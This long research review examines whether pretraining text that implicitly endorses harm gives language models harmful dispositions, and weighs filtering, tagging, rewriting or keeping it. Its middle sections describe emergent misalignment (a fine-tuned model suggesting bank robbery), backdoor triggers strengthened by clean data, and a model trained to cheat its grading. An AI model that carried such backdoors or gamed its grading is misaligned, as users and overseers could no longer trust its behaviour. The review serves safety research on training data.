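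The researchers should also read a sample of the pages that the filter removed. Together, the two samples would give the filter's recall on explicit and implicit endorsement, and these measured values could replace the 80 and 20 per cent in the calculation above. Weighting each page by its length and by how often it is repeated would show how much of the training text it represents.

Readers will disagree about some pages even with good instructions, so the study should report both the share of pages on which all three readers saw an endorsement of harm and the share on which at least one did. If the first were 0.1 per cent and the second 0.4, the estimate would depend heavily on whose reading a developer adopts.

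## What a model learns from implicit endorsement

A pretraining corpus might contain a few thousand posts like the neighbour's, along with posts by the group that calls arson "gardening". A model trained on them could acquire knowledge, which would let it explain to a user what "gardening" means. It could acquire a habit, such as adding a cheerful remark about matches whenever it continues a thread about hostels. Or it could acquire a disposition to approve of the harm, which could lead it to recommend a lighter sentence for the man who set the fire.

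A model can have one of these without the others. A detective may know a gang's slang without sharing its aims, and a model trained only on newspaper articles about the code might do the same. "Approve" here means a pattern in what the model produces. A model is disposed to approve of arson if its answers favour arson in many situations, including ones that look nothing like the posts it trained on.

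Most of the relevant experiments use fine-tuning, in which researchers train a finished model further on a small set of chosen examples. Six thousand examples can make up an entire fine-tuning set, but they would be a tiny part of a pretraining corpus with billions of documents. A strong effect in fine-tuning may therefore be weak or absent in pretraining.

### Knowing what a code means

Models learn some coded meanings in training. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 about dog whistles without showing it any posts that used them, so it had to rely on its training. For 80.3 per cent of the dog whistles, at least one of its 12 answers gave the covert meaning, though only about 44 per cent of all its answers were right.

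GPT-3 did better on political terms than on internet slang (56.0 against 29.4 per cent of answers). This fits the researchers' suggestion that it learned some meanings from articles exposing them, but the gap would also appear if internet slang were rarer in the training data.

The meaning of coded language is the least worrying of the three things a model could learn. A filter needs this knowledge to catch coded posts, and a chatbot needs it to warn a parent about what a child's messages mean.

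### Writing in the same way

There is less evidence about writing habits. *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models* (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o-mini. The models' text repeated stereotypes about African Americans' upbringing in extremely positive wording. The paper suggests that the stereotypes probably came from the training data. A toxicity scorer would probably not flag a warm paragraph about hardship and resilience, even if the model wrote nearly the same paragraph about every Black character.

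The warm tone and the stereotype may come from different stages of training. After pretraining, developers usually use human feedback to train a model towards answers that people prefer, which tend to be polite. A model could therefore learn a stereotype from crude text in pretraining and politeness from human feedback, without copying politely racist prose. Comparing the same model before and after this later training would help show where the politeness came from.

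A model's ability to write veiled hostility also doesn't show that it does so habitually. DeepSeek produced thousands of polite hostile arguments for SoftHateBench, but only because researchers asked for them step by step. To measure a habit, researchers would have to count how often a model writes such text when nobody has asked for it.

### Prejudice beneath polite answers

The best-known evidence of a hidden disposition concerns dialect. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, studied how language models judge speakers of African American English. They adapted a method from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and rate the speakers:

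1. Take a tweet in African American English, such as one that begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and a version in standard American English with the same meaning.
2. Put each into a sentence of the form "A person who says '...' tends to be".
3. Record the probability that the model gives to adjectives such as "lazy" or "intelligent" as the next word.
4. Compare the probabilities for the two dialects.

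The researchers used 2,019 such pairs, along with unpaired tweets, on 12 versions of five models. The prompts never mentioned race. For comparison, the team also asked the models about African Americans directly. These are the adjectives most strongly associated with each kind of prompt:

| Model | Asked about African Americans | Given text in African American English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, no human feedback | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy |
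| GPT-3.5, with human feedback | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| GPT-4, with human feedback | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

Human feedback seems to have changed the models' output about the group when it was named, but not what they associated with its dialect. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller ones, but more hidden prejudice.

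The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* tested models on hypothetical trials in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant. The models chose conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English. For defendants already found guilty of murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7 per cent of cases with African American English and 22.8 per cent with standard English. The trials were unrealistic, but the difference shows that the association can affect a model's decisions as well as the adjectives it chooses.

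Hofmann and colleagues argue that data filtering and human feedback remove open racism, but nothing in the usual training process removes covert racism, so the model learns it. The comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 gives some support to the claim about human feedback. The claim about filtering remains a hypothesis, because the researchers did not train models on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same corpus.

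### Later tests of dialect prejudice

Newer models show the same prejudice, although its size depends on the test. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the same pairs of tweets on 12 traits. When the models rated each tweet alone, most differences were small to moderate. They rated the standard versions 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations more articulate, while the gap for determination was negligible. When the models rated both versions together, the gaps generally grew, by about half on average for DeepSeek-V3.

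Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse in side-by-side ratings, which they present as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' earlier result. But the two studies measured different things. Kondapally and colleagues showed a tweet with its dialect labelled, whereas Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans directly. A model could easily praise the group by name and still rate its members' writing lower, as some people do.

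Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on 260 sentences, each in four kinds of English. They measured how strongly the models associated each dialect with adjectives about tenants, neighbours and roommates:

q = log P(adjective | dialect) − log P(adjective | standard English)

A q of 0 means that the dialect makes no difference. For negative adjectives, the average q was 0.154 for African American English, meaning that such an adjective was about 17 per cent more likely (e^0.154 ≈ 1.17). For Nigerian Pidgin it was 0.123, or about 13 per cent. These effects are small, only modestly larger than the differences the method produced for trivial facts, such as whether someone likes red or blue.

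The study also suggests a rival explanation, that models judge a dialect badly when they have trouble processing it. Nigerian Pidgin raised the probability of "loud" and "quiet" by nearly the same amount, which looks more like confusion than a stereotype. The models were also worst at predicting text in the two dialects they penalised. Abdullah and Orji report a correlation of 0.92 between that difficulty and the negative scores, but it was calculated from four averages, one for each kind of English. Hofmann and colleagues had tested a version of this explanation with Appalachian English and garbled text, and concluded that it couldn't account for their results.

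If unfamiliarity does contribute, filters may cause some of the prejudice by deleting text written in African American English. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that the dialect makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in major datasets, and that filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. A model would then have little of the speakers' own writing to learn from. Open mockery of the dialect may also be a source of the prejudice. Dialect prejudice therefore shows that a model can hold a hostile association while giving polite answers, but it doesn't show that the model learned the association from implicit hostility in the corpus.

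### Bad advice in clean language

Fine-tuning experiments give clearer evidence of cause because the researchers choose the training examples. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues found that training GPT-4o to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) defines it as an increase in misaligned behaviour that fine-tuning causes outside the subject of the training data, and that isn't just a loss of competence.

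Bad advice in clean language has the same effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. It also wrote a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. The obviously wrong answers were often absurd, such as telling someone never to see a doctor, while the subtly wrong ones included technical detail and were harder to spot.

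The researchers fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set and tested them with 44 unrelated prompts. Correct advice caused no general misalignment, but both kinds of wrong advice did. One copy was trained only on bad car maintenance advice. When a user asked it for quick ways to make money, its suggestions included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This seems to support the idea that plausible text does more damage, but the scoring may explain part of the difference. The researchers discarded absurd answers as incoherent and sampled again, and models trained on obviously wrong advice gave more absurd answers.

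There is also evidence that the writer's implied intention matters. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker describes changing the prompts so that the user asked for insecure code and gave a reason. Training on those examples caused almost no misalignment. Evidently, a model does not learn the same thing from a teacher demonstrating a security hole as from a programmer slipping one into a customer's software. The difference lies in the context, as with the remark about matches.

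*Emergent Misalignment and the Anthropic Dispute* outlines one theory, that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters and later training selects one of them. Bad advice in the training data would then be evidence that the assistant is a malicious character in general. Wang and colleagues found support for part of this theory in a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o that they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, so it existed before the model was trained on bad advice. Weakening it made the fine-tuned models less misaligned.

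Soligo and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, add a reason why the lesson spreads. A model can learn to give bad advice in only one area, but general misalignment fits the training data better and is more robust to disturbance. It also has more influence on how the model processes ordinary pretraining text.

These results are weak evidence about the effect of web pages that recommend cheating customers. Wang and colleagues' main datasets came from a language model. With human-written text, broad misalignment appeared only when the original model was already slightly misaligned or the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes related work that traced persona patterns to pretraining documents. Text formatted as instructions and responses, or phrased like a model's output, seemed to matter for turning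 those patterns into misaligned behaviour. The neighbour's post has neither feature, so it may have less effect than a chatbot transcript that expresses the same attitude.

### Harmless facts that add up

Even true and harmless statements can change how a model behaves. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird's name with one of 208 American bird names that appeared in an 1838 book and are no longer used. The model began to answer other questions like a person from the 19th century. Each name was harmless on its own, but together they were good evidence of when the speaker lived.

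Betley and colleagues also worked with biographical facts that are individually harmless but together can make a model broadly misaligned. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) likewise found that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a model.

This is a problem for any filter that judges one document at a time. Tom's admirers might post a birthday greeting, a description of his cell and a recipe for his favourite cake, and no single post would give a labeller much to act on. But the fine-tuning sets that Betley and colleagues used were far more uniform than a web corpus. Every answer about birds pointed to the same century, while a web corpus includes writing by Tom's admirers, his victims' families and many people who have never heard of him. The effect was also much weaker in the open-weight models they tested.

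### Pretraining on stories about AI

The most direct pretraining experiment is on a different subject. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse as an AI assistant if its corpus describes AI systems behaving badly. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each and changed only the text about AI. They left one corpus unfiltered and removed most discussion of AI from another. They also made two more copies of the unfiltered corpus and added synthetic documents, equal to about 1 per cent of the tokens, in which AI systems faced a dangerous choice. The AI systems took the bad option in one copy and the good option in the other.

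The researchers then gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions. These are the percentages of cases in which the models chose the misaligned action, before any later safety training:

| Training corpus | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31 | 22 |
| Documents on misaligned AI added | 51 | 40 |
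| Documents on aligned AI added | 9 | 6 |

Adding documents on misaligned AI raised the figure from 45 to 51 per cent, but made no difference in scenarios the documents didn't cover. This looks more like knowledge of particular stories than a general disposition. Documents on aligned AI had a much larger effect, which carried over to the other scenarios.

After later training, however, the model with the added bad examples chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model. Some of the harm did last when the researchers added the bad examples only near the end of pretraining. The benefit of good examples also lasted. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action in 9 per cent of cases, compared with 34 per cent for the unfiltered model.

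Tice and colleagues show that a modest share of pretraining text can change a model's choices. Applying this to implicit hate requires several further assumptions. Their documents were about AI, and the test told the model that it was an AI, so the model could connect the documents to itself in a way that a post about a hostel doesn't allow. The documents also described the AI's choice and its reasons openly, in thousands of versions for each scenario. Implicit endorsement is probably well under 1 per cent of a filtered corpus and is spread across many kinds of harm.

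### When clean text strengthens bad text

*Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reports cases in which a few bad documents did substantial harm even though good ones far outnumbered them. The paper studies backdoors, which are behaviours that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in the prompt.

In one experiment, researchers reused the archaic bird names but put the name Michael in front of each request. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on 600 of these examples had little effect, and 8.1 per cent of its answers to Michael sounded like the 19th century. When the researchers added 20,000 examples in which other users received modern bird names, the figure rose to 71.9 per cent for Michael and stayed low for everyone else. The model that judged the answers was lenient, so the true rates may be lower.

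The effect also appeared with harmful behaviour. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on examples in which an assistant, told that only the grade matters, cheats the grading of its work. When trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7 per cent of the time under that instruction. When clean examples made up four fifths of the data, the rate was 15.7 per cent. Under an ordinary instruction, the rate stayed about the same as the untrained model's.

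Clarke and colleagues explain this with a simple model. In the bad examples, the task and the trigger always occur together, so nothing shows which of them goes with the odd behaviour. Clean examples contain the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the likelier cause. The share of the behaviour that the model shows when the trigger appears is

L = 1 / (1 + c/nₚ + c/(a + q·n꜀))

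Here nₚ is the number of poisoned examples, n꜀ is the number of clean ones, and q measures, from 0 to 1, how closely the clean examples resemble the poisoned ones. The constants a and c represent how hard it is to make the model link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger. With 5,000 poisoned examples, no clean data, and the illustrative values a = 50 and c = 1,500, L is about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matching clean examples raises L to 0.76, but adding unrelated ones leaves it at 0.03.

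A web corpus could contain triggers that nobody planted. For example, posts that praise attackers may come mostly from one forum with its own layout and slang, while other forums discuss the same attacks without praise. The harmless threads could help a model link the praise to the first forum's style. A prompt in that style could then bring out the praise, but ordinary questions wouldn't, so a safety test might miss it.

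This is still speculation. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models and a simple image classifier on data they built for the purpose, and they did not test pretraining. Real forums rarely have a mark that appears in every bad post and no good one. But the results do undermine the assumption that a batch of documents is safe to add because training on it alone did no harm.

### Does implicit text teach more than slurs do?

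Some of these findings suggest that implicit endorsement may be worse training data than open abuse. Filters leave more of it in the corpus. Later safety training stops a model from using slurs but doesn't remove the attitudes it expresses in polite prose. And because implicit endorsement looks like normal writing, a model applies what it learns from it to letters, summaries and advice, whereas slurs stay confined to abusive threads.

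The claim about filters is probably right about proportions, although lenient filters leave plenty of open abuse too.

*Dialect prejudice* supports the claim about safety training, at least for the methods used on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Results from fine-tuning experiments are more mixed. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment that insecure code had caused. However, Clarke and colleagues cite earlier work in which such remedies fixed a model's behaviour on ordinary prompts but left it misaligned on prompts that resembled the bad training data.

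The claim about normal writing is the weakest. None of these studies compared implicit endorsement with slurs. Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of wrong advice, neither of them abusive, and found only a slight difference. Clarke and colleagues' results may count against the claim. When they removed the names from their number-list experiments, so that nothing in the prompts set the poisoned examples apart, the hidden behaviour disappeared in all nine settings they tried. If veiled endorsement were indistinguishable from normal prose, the far larger amount of harmless prose might outweigh it. But veiled endorsement does have distinguishing features, such as its subject, so a model might learn to write hostile text when hostels come up and pleasant text otherwise.

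The argument also assumes that a model learns approval that the text never states. Recent models still miss many conversational hints, and a model that misses what the matches imply can't learn approval from them. It could still learn something from the neighbour's post, which mentions peace and children playing after the words "since the hostel went". A model can learn that association without understanding the hint. An open call to burn the hostels would teach approval more plainly, but it would also contain violent words that later training can target.

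In a direct test, researchers would pretrain otherwise identical models, one on open endorsements of harmful acts, one on the same number of implicit endorsements of those acts, and a control on neutral reports of them. They would then ask each model to explain implicit endorsements, count how often it produced similar ones unprompted, and have it make decisions about the people concerned, both before and after safety training. Each of Tice and colleagues' full training runs took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip, but they also got large effects by adding documents in only the last 1 per cent of training. A first version of the test could therefore start from an existing model and use far less computing time.

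## Whether to remove, tag or keep it

Developers have to decide what to do with posts like the neighbour's before anyone has run such a test. The argument for deleting them has three premises:

1. Text that implicitly endorses harm makes a model more inclined to approve of harm.
2. Developers can find this text without losing too much else.
3. A model doesn't need it.

People disagree about whether to remove, tag or keep this text. A developer can also rewrite it, or keep it and add better examples.

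### Whether the text changes the model

Unsafe training text affects a model's behaviour. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing a model's behaviour to its training data, reports that three existing models all behaved worse on all three tests after training on data that included a small proportion of unsafe examples. On one test, Llama 3.1 8B gave unsafe answers 40.7 per cent of the time, compared with 32.0 per cent after training on harmless examples alone.

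Developers can correct a model after pretraining, but Maini and colleagues found that such corrections can be fragile. Safety training reduced the share of harmful requests their ordinary model obeyed to 1.6 per cent, but further training on harmless maths problems raised it to 38.8 per cent.

Neither result is about veiled text. The unsafe examples in *DATE-LM* came from chatbot safety datasets, and the maths experiment doesn't show which pages made the model willing to obey. The premise is plausible, mainly because fine-tuning on bad advice in clean language can misalign a model, but nobody has shown that a few thousand hints in a pretraining corpus have the same effect.

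### What a search costs

Suppose that a detector has a recall of 90 per cent and wrongly flags 2 per cent of innocent pages. A developer runs it on 100,000 pages, of which 100 (0.1 per cent) endorse harm. The detector catches 90 of the 100. It also flags 2 per cent of the other 99,900, or 1,998 pages. That is about 22 innocent pages for each guilty one. In general,

innocent pages flagged per guilty page = f(1 − p) / (r·p)

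where p is the share of pages that endorse harm, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate. Perfect recall would barely help, since the ratio would still be 20 to 1. To bring it down to 1 to 1, the detector could wrongly flag only 0.09 per cent of innocent pages. If recall were 20 per cent, which is more realistic for veiled text, the ratio would be 100 to 1.

A supporter of removal can fairly reply that the volume lost is still small, since it is only about 2 per cent of the corpus and quality filters routinely discard far more. But the false alarms won't be a random sample, because they will include histories of massacres, recovery diaries and arguments against the views the developer wants to remove.

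Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, measured this for a filter that doesn't depend on particular words. Researchers write a trigger phrase, a short statement of the view they want to remove. A language model then computes log P(trigger | page), the log-probability that the phrase follows the page. For the forum page, the trigger might be "Someone should burn down the other hostels." A good model could give that sentence a much higher probability after the neighbour's remarks than after a complaint about bins, even though the neighbour uses no violent word.

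The trigger would also be fairly likely after the criminologist's passage about attacks on hostels, because the subject is the same. Eleven people labelled a sample of pages from the experiment:

| Label | Pages proposed for removal | Pages proposed for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 9.4% | 0.7% |
| Discusses harm or argues against it | 5.9% | 0.8% |
| Harmless | 83.2% | 92.7% |
| Unreadable or not in English | 1.6% | 5.9% |

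The filter flagged more than nine innocent pages for each harmful one. It also missed many harmful pages, because they made up 0.7 per cent of the very large set it kept. If the labelled pages were typical, its recall was between 35 and 61 per cent, depending on whether the removal set was the 3.7 per cent of the corpus that the team finally deleted or the top 10 per cent of scores. The filter could also subtract the score of an opposite phrase, such as "Someone should protect the other hostels", so that pages on the subject score highly only if they match the harmful phrase more closely than its opposite.

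The method found text that other tools missed, and Perspective rated most of the removed pages as non-toxic. Models trained on the filtered corpus produced less toxic text than models trained with a blocklist alone, and they did better on two tests of general language ability. But the filter needed a model with 1.5 billion parameters, since smaller ones did not reliably find related text. Triggers about politics worked better than triggers about sexism or homophobia. The model received only the opening of each page, up to 384 tokens including the trigger, which is enough for the forum page but would miss a hint at the end of a long essay.

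### A filter built for weapons information

Prompting a strong model with a written policy seems like the obvious improvement. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a study from Anthropic, compared six classifiers for detecting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, using documents that language models had written for the test. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a written policy had the highest F1, 0.96, and a much smaller model fine-tuned on labelled examples scored 0.94.

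Sonnet was too expensive to run on a whole corpus, so the researchers filtered the data with the small model, either alone or followed by a prompted check, and pretrained models on the results. Filtering with the small model alone reduced accuracy on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would give 25 per cent, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. General abilities did not drop significantly. The filter with the prompted check failed, slightly raising accuracy on the same test.

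Chen and colleagues suggest that real web pages differ from the generated documents, and that a short policy may not capture a subtle definition of harm as well as labelled examples do. Both problems would probably be worse for implicit endorsement. The researchers discovered the failure because they could test the finished models on weapons. No comparable test exists for whether a model has picked up approval of arson from hints, so a developer could easily choose the wrong filter and never find out. Chen and colleagues also propose extending the approach to documents that encourage deception or sabotage by AI systems, which would mean filtering for endorsement as well as information.

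Removing individual tokens instead of whole documents can also reduce the loss of useful knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep models from learning medicine, a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving biology. In one version of token filtering, the medical words stayed in the model's input, but it was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced the words. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens did less damage to biology than removing documents. The largest model trained with blank markers was only as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth.

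On the forum page, this approach would remove the neighbour's sentences and keep those about bins and parking. Because no single sentence contains the hint, the classifier would have to judge each word using the text on both sides of it, as Rathi and Radford's does. They found that a poor classifier can still work if developers lower its threshold and remove more text. Removing more text is easier to accept for medicine, which has its own vocabulary, than for hints made of ordinary words.

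### Whether a model needs it

The usual objection to removal is that a model needs examples of harmful text to learn to recognise it. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence for this in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They filtered C4 with Perspective at several thresholds and pretrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on each version. Models trained on more strictly filtered data produced less toxic text but were worse at identifying it, even after fine-tuning on that task. Filtering also affected accuracy on unrelated questions. Removing the most toxic 2 per cent of the corpus made almost no difference, but removing 14 per cent lowered question-answering scores by an average of 1.2 per cent, and removing 39 per cent lowered them by 2.7 per cent.

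Some of that loss may come from training on less text. But Longpre and colleagues also tried the reverse, deleting the 8 per cent of pages with the lowest toxicity scores. The resulting model was the best at identifying toxicity on every dataset, including ToxiGen, and its question-answering scores rose by 1.7 per cent.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, went further and added toxic text on purpose. They trained models with a billion parameters on C4 plus varying amounts of text from 4chan. They then tried to make the models less toxic in several ways, including steering, which shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity. These are average toxicity scores, out of 100, for text that the models wrote in response to ToxiGen prompts:

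| Correction | C4 only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Training on 4chan text made the uncorrected model more toxic but the corrected models less so. Raising the share of 4chan text above 10 per cent made the steered models more toxic again. Weak steering had little effect on either model's general language ability, but strong steering noticeably damaged it, more so in the model trained on 4chan.

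Li and colleagues explain this with a measure of entanglement. A model represents each feature as a direction in its internal space, and a feature's entanglement is its closest overlap with any other:

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ| over all other features j

A model has more features than dimensions, so some of the directions that represent them must overlap. In a tiny test model, a rare feature overlapped heavily with others until the researchers added more examples of it. If toxicity is rare in a corpus, steering a model away from it may therefore disturb unrelated abilities.

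This is a good reason not to assume that cleaner data gives a safer model, but only weak support for keeping the neighbour's post. Text from 4chan is often crude, and 10 per cent is far more than the share of implicit endorsement in any ordinary corpus. Perspective also scored the outputs, so a steered model that had replaced slurs with polite hostility would have looked like a success.

Maini and colleagues report a similar effect with web text. After the maths training, a model pretrained only on pages with a harm score of 0 obeyed 43.8 per cent of harmful requests, compared with 38.8 per cent for one pretrained on everything. In the follow-up study *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, models trained only on safe text were also the least safe straight after pretraining. But under this scoring system, mild swearing is enough to give a page a score of 1, so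 the safe-only training data excluded far more than endorsements of harm, including most of the pages that report harm or argue against it.

By contrast, filters seem to remove scientific knowledge durably. *Deep Ignorance* suggests that precise facts come from a small set of documents, while a tendency such as toxicity doesn't depend on precise knowledge. Rathi and Radford offer an explanation for why refusals work after filtering for knowledge but not after filtering for toxicity. A model that has never trained on medical words can learn to refuse medical questions by detecting unfamiliar words. Toxic text mostly uses familiar words in a different way, so it lacks this cue. Implicit endorsement is an extreme case, because all of its words are familiar.

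Supporters of removal can still reasonably answer that a developer could delete coded endorsements and keep the pages that explain them. A model can learn about veiled hostility from those explanations, as GPT-3 may have done with dog whistles. None of these experiments tested this approach, because their filters removed both endorsements and explanations. It would also require a filter that can tell the two apart, so the difficulty of finding coded endorsements would remain.

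### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini and colleagues designed their corpus to keep the information in harmful pages without the harm. A language model rewrote pages with scores of 1 to 3 as lessons, podcasts or conversations that explain why the subject is sensitive. Pages with scores of 4 or 5 became dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and gives its reasons. The model also turned the refusals into articles with a moral lesson. Finally, the team added tags to harmful text. They tested each step on models with 1.7 billion parameters, again after training on maths:

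| Training text | Harmful requests obeyed |
|---|---|
| Everything, unaltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten pages added | 33.6% |
| Refusals added | 25.1% |
| Moral lessons added | 23.0% |
| Tags added and used during generation | 8.3% |

Scores on general tests stayed about the same. In Maini and colleagues' figures, rewriting lowered the rate by about ten points, refusals by more than eight, and the moral lessons by two, or by five if the 20.0 per cent given in their text is right. These figures don't support their claim that the lessons brought the largest gain. The gain from refusals is the least surprising, since the test consisted of harmful requests. The test did not measure whether a model approves of harm when nobody asks for help with it.

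Rewriting can save useful pages that a filter would delete, but it also changes pages that needed no changes. One published example rewrites an archive's caption for a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. The new version begins with a child asking a parent about a picture of people hanging from trees. The opening, as printed, explains that lynching was wrong but omits the town and the year.

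Rewriting text to remove toxicity can turn an explicit endorsement of harm into an implicit one. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes rewriting a corpus to remove toxicity while keeping the meaning of each passage. Models trained on the result were much less toxic and wrote slightly less well. But if a passage calls for burning hostels, a version with the same meaning and no toxic words is still an endorsement of burning them. *SoftHateBench* used a similar method to produce polite hostility. A rewriter therefore has to change the stance of a harmful passage as well as its vocabulary, and someone has to check the result with a tool that can detect more than rude words.

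### Tagging it

A tag lets a model learn from harmful text without treating it as an example to follow. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, called this conditional training:

1. A classifier scores every sentence in the corpus.
2. A program puts a "good" marker before sentences with acceptable scores and a "bad" marker before the rest.
3. The model trains on all the text, markers included, and learns what kind of sentence follows each one.
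4. When people use the model, the program starts the output with the "good" marker.

The experiments used models with 124 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Average toxicity fell from 0.0141 with ordinary training to 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering also reduced toxicity, but conditional training reduced it further and kept more of the model's general ability. Conditional training worked best when the markers were present from the beginning. The conditionally trained models still became more toxic over ten rounds of increasingly hostile prompts, though far less than the ordinary model.

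Korbak and colleagues used the same classifier, Detoxify, to choose the markers and to grade the output, which could exaggerate the markers' benefit. Li and colleagues tried two similar schemes, using Perspective for both labelling and grading. The two schemes cut toxicity from 41.4 to 22.0 and 19.0 on ToxiGen prompts, but only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts.

Maini and colleagues instead inserted a warning tag at random places in harmful text, and never in safe text. At each step of generation, a program takes several possible continuations, checks how likely the model is to produce the tag after each one, and discards the half where the tag is most likely. This accounts for the fall from 23.0 to 8.3 per cent in the table. When they introduced the tag only after pretraining, the model obeyed about 30 per cent of harmful requests.

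*When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* reports that tag-based generation worked best when the tagged text was included from the start of pretraining, although the models then refused slightly more harmless requests. With ordinary generation, it was usually better to train on safe text for the first 20 to 60 per cent of pretraining and then add the treated text.

### When the tagger misses the same text

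Tagging has one clear advantage over removal. The 1,998 innocent pages in the earlier example would stay in the corpus, so a developer could afford a more sensitive detector. But a tag does nothing for text that the detector misses. The share of harmful text among everything marked "good" is

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

With p at 0.1 per cent and f at 2 per cent, a recall of 90 per cent would reduce the share to 0.01 per cent. A recall of 20 per cent would reduce it only to 0.08. A filter with the same errors would leave exactly the same share in the corpus. Each option handles the two kinds of error differently:

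| Option | Harmful text the detector misses | Innocent text it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Remove pages | Stays | Lost |
| Remove passages | Stays | Partly lost |
| Tag | Stays, marked as good | Stays, marked as bad |
| Rewrite | Stays | Altered |

Marking the neighbour's post as good could be slightly worse than leaving it unmarked, because whenever someone uses the model, the program prompts it for text marked good. Wrongly marking text as bad matters too. If a tagger often flags African American English, as toxicity filters tend to, the model may learn to associate the dialect with insults and threats.

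A model might still generalise beyond its tags. If it learns to predict the warning marker around open praise of arson, it may also predict it around veiled praise that the tagger missed. Rathi and Radford found some support for this in their classifiers. Those that classified individual tokens could improve on weak labels, but those that classified whole documents could not. However, they studied medical text, where neighbouring words give more help. Developers could test the idea with little effort by pairing veiled posts that the tagger missed with harmless posts on the same subjects, then comparing the probability a trained model assigns to the marker in each.

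Tags also don't prevent a model from learning what the text contains, and Chen and colleagues warn that users might extract that knowledge with the right prompts. This is a serious objection for weapons information, but it matters much less for coded posts that contain little dangerous information, such as one that mentions the price of matches.

### Leaving it in and adding good examples

A developer could instead leave the text unchanged and add writing that shows better judgement. This needs no detector, so a coded endorsement that every filter misses is no harder to deal with than a slur. The best evidence comes from *Alignment Pretraining*, where documents about well-behaved AI systems had a much larger effect than documents about badly behaved ones.

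That result may not carry over to hostility between people. It is easy to write thousands of stories in which an AI makes the right choice, but approval of harm takes many forms, and kind stories about asylum seekers might not affect what a model learns from posts about staff on sponsored visas. Clarke and colleagues found that clean examples can also strengthen a hidden behaviour if they make its trigger stand out. A developer would have to test the finished model with prompts written in the style of the forums where the praise appears, as well as with ordinary questions.

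Developers can also combine removal with training on good examples. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes filtering the pretraining corpus, training a separate model on safety data, and using that model as one of two teachers for the final one. The report doesn't separate the effects of these steps, so it can't show how much the filtering contributed.

### Contested political speech

The strongest objection to removal is that people disagree, for political reasons, about which inferences count as endorsing harm. Even a detector that always drew the right inference would need a policy on that question. In disputes over code words, a question about meaning quickly becomes one about whose position is acceptable.

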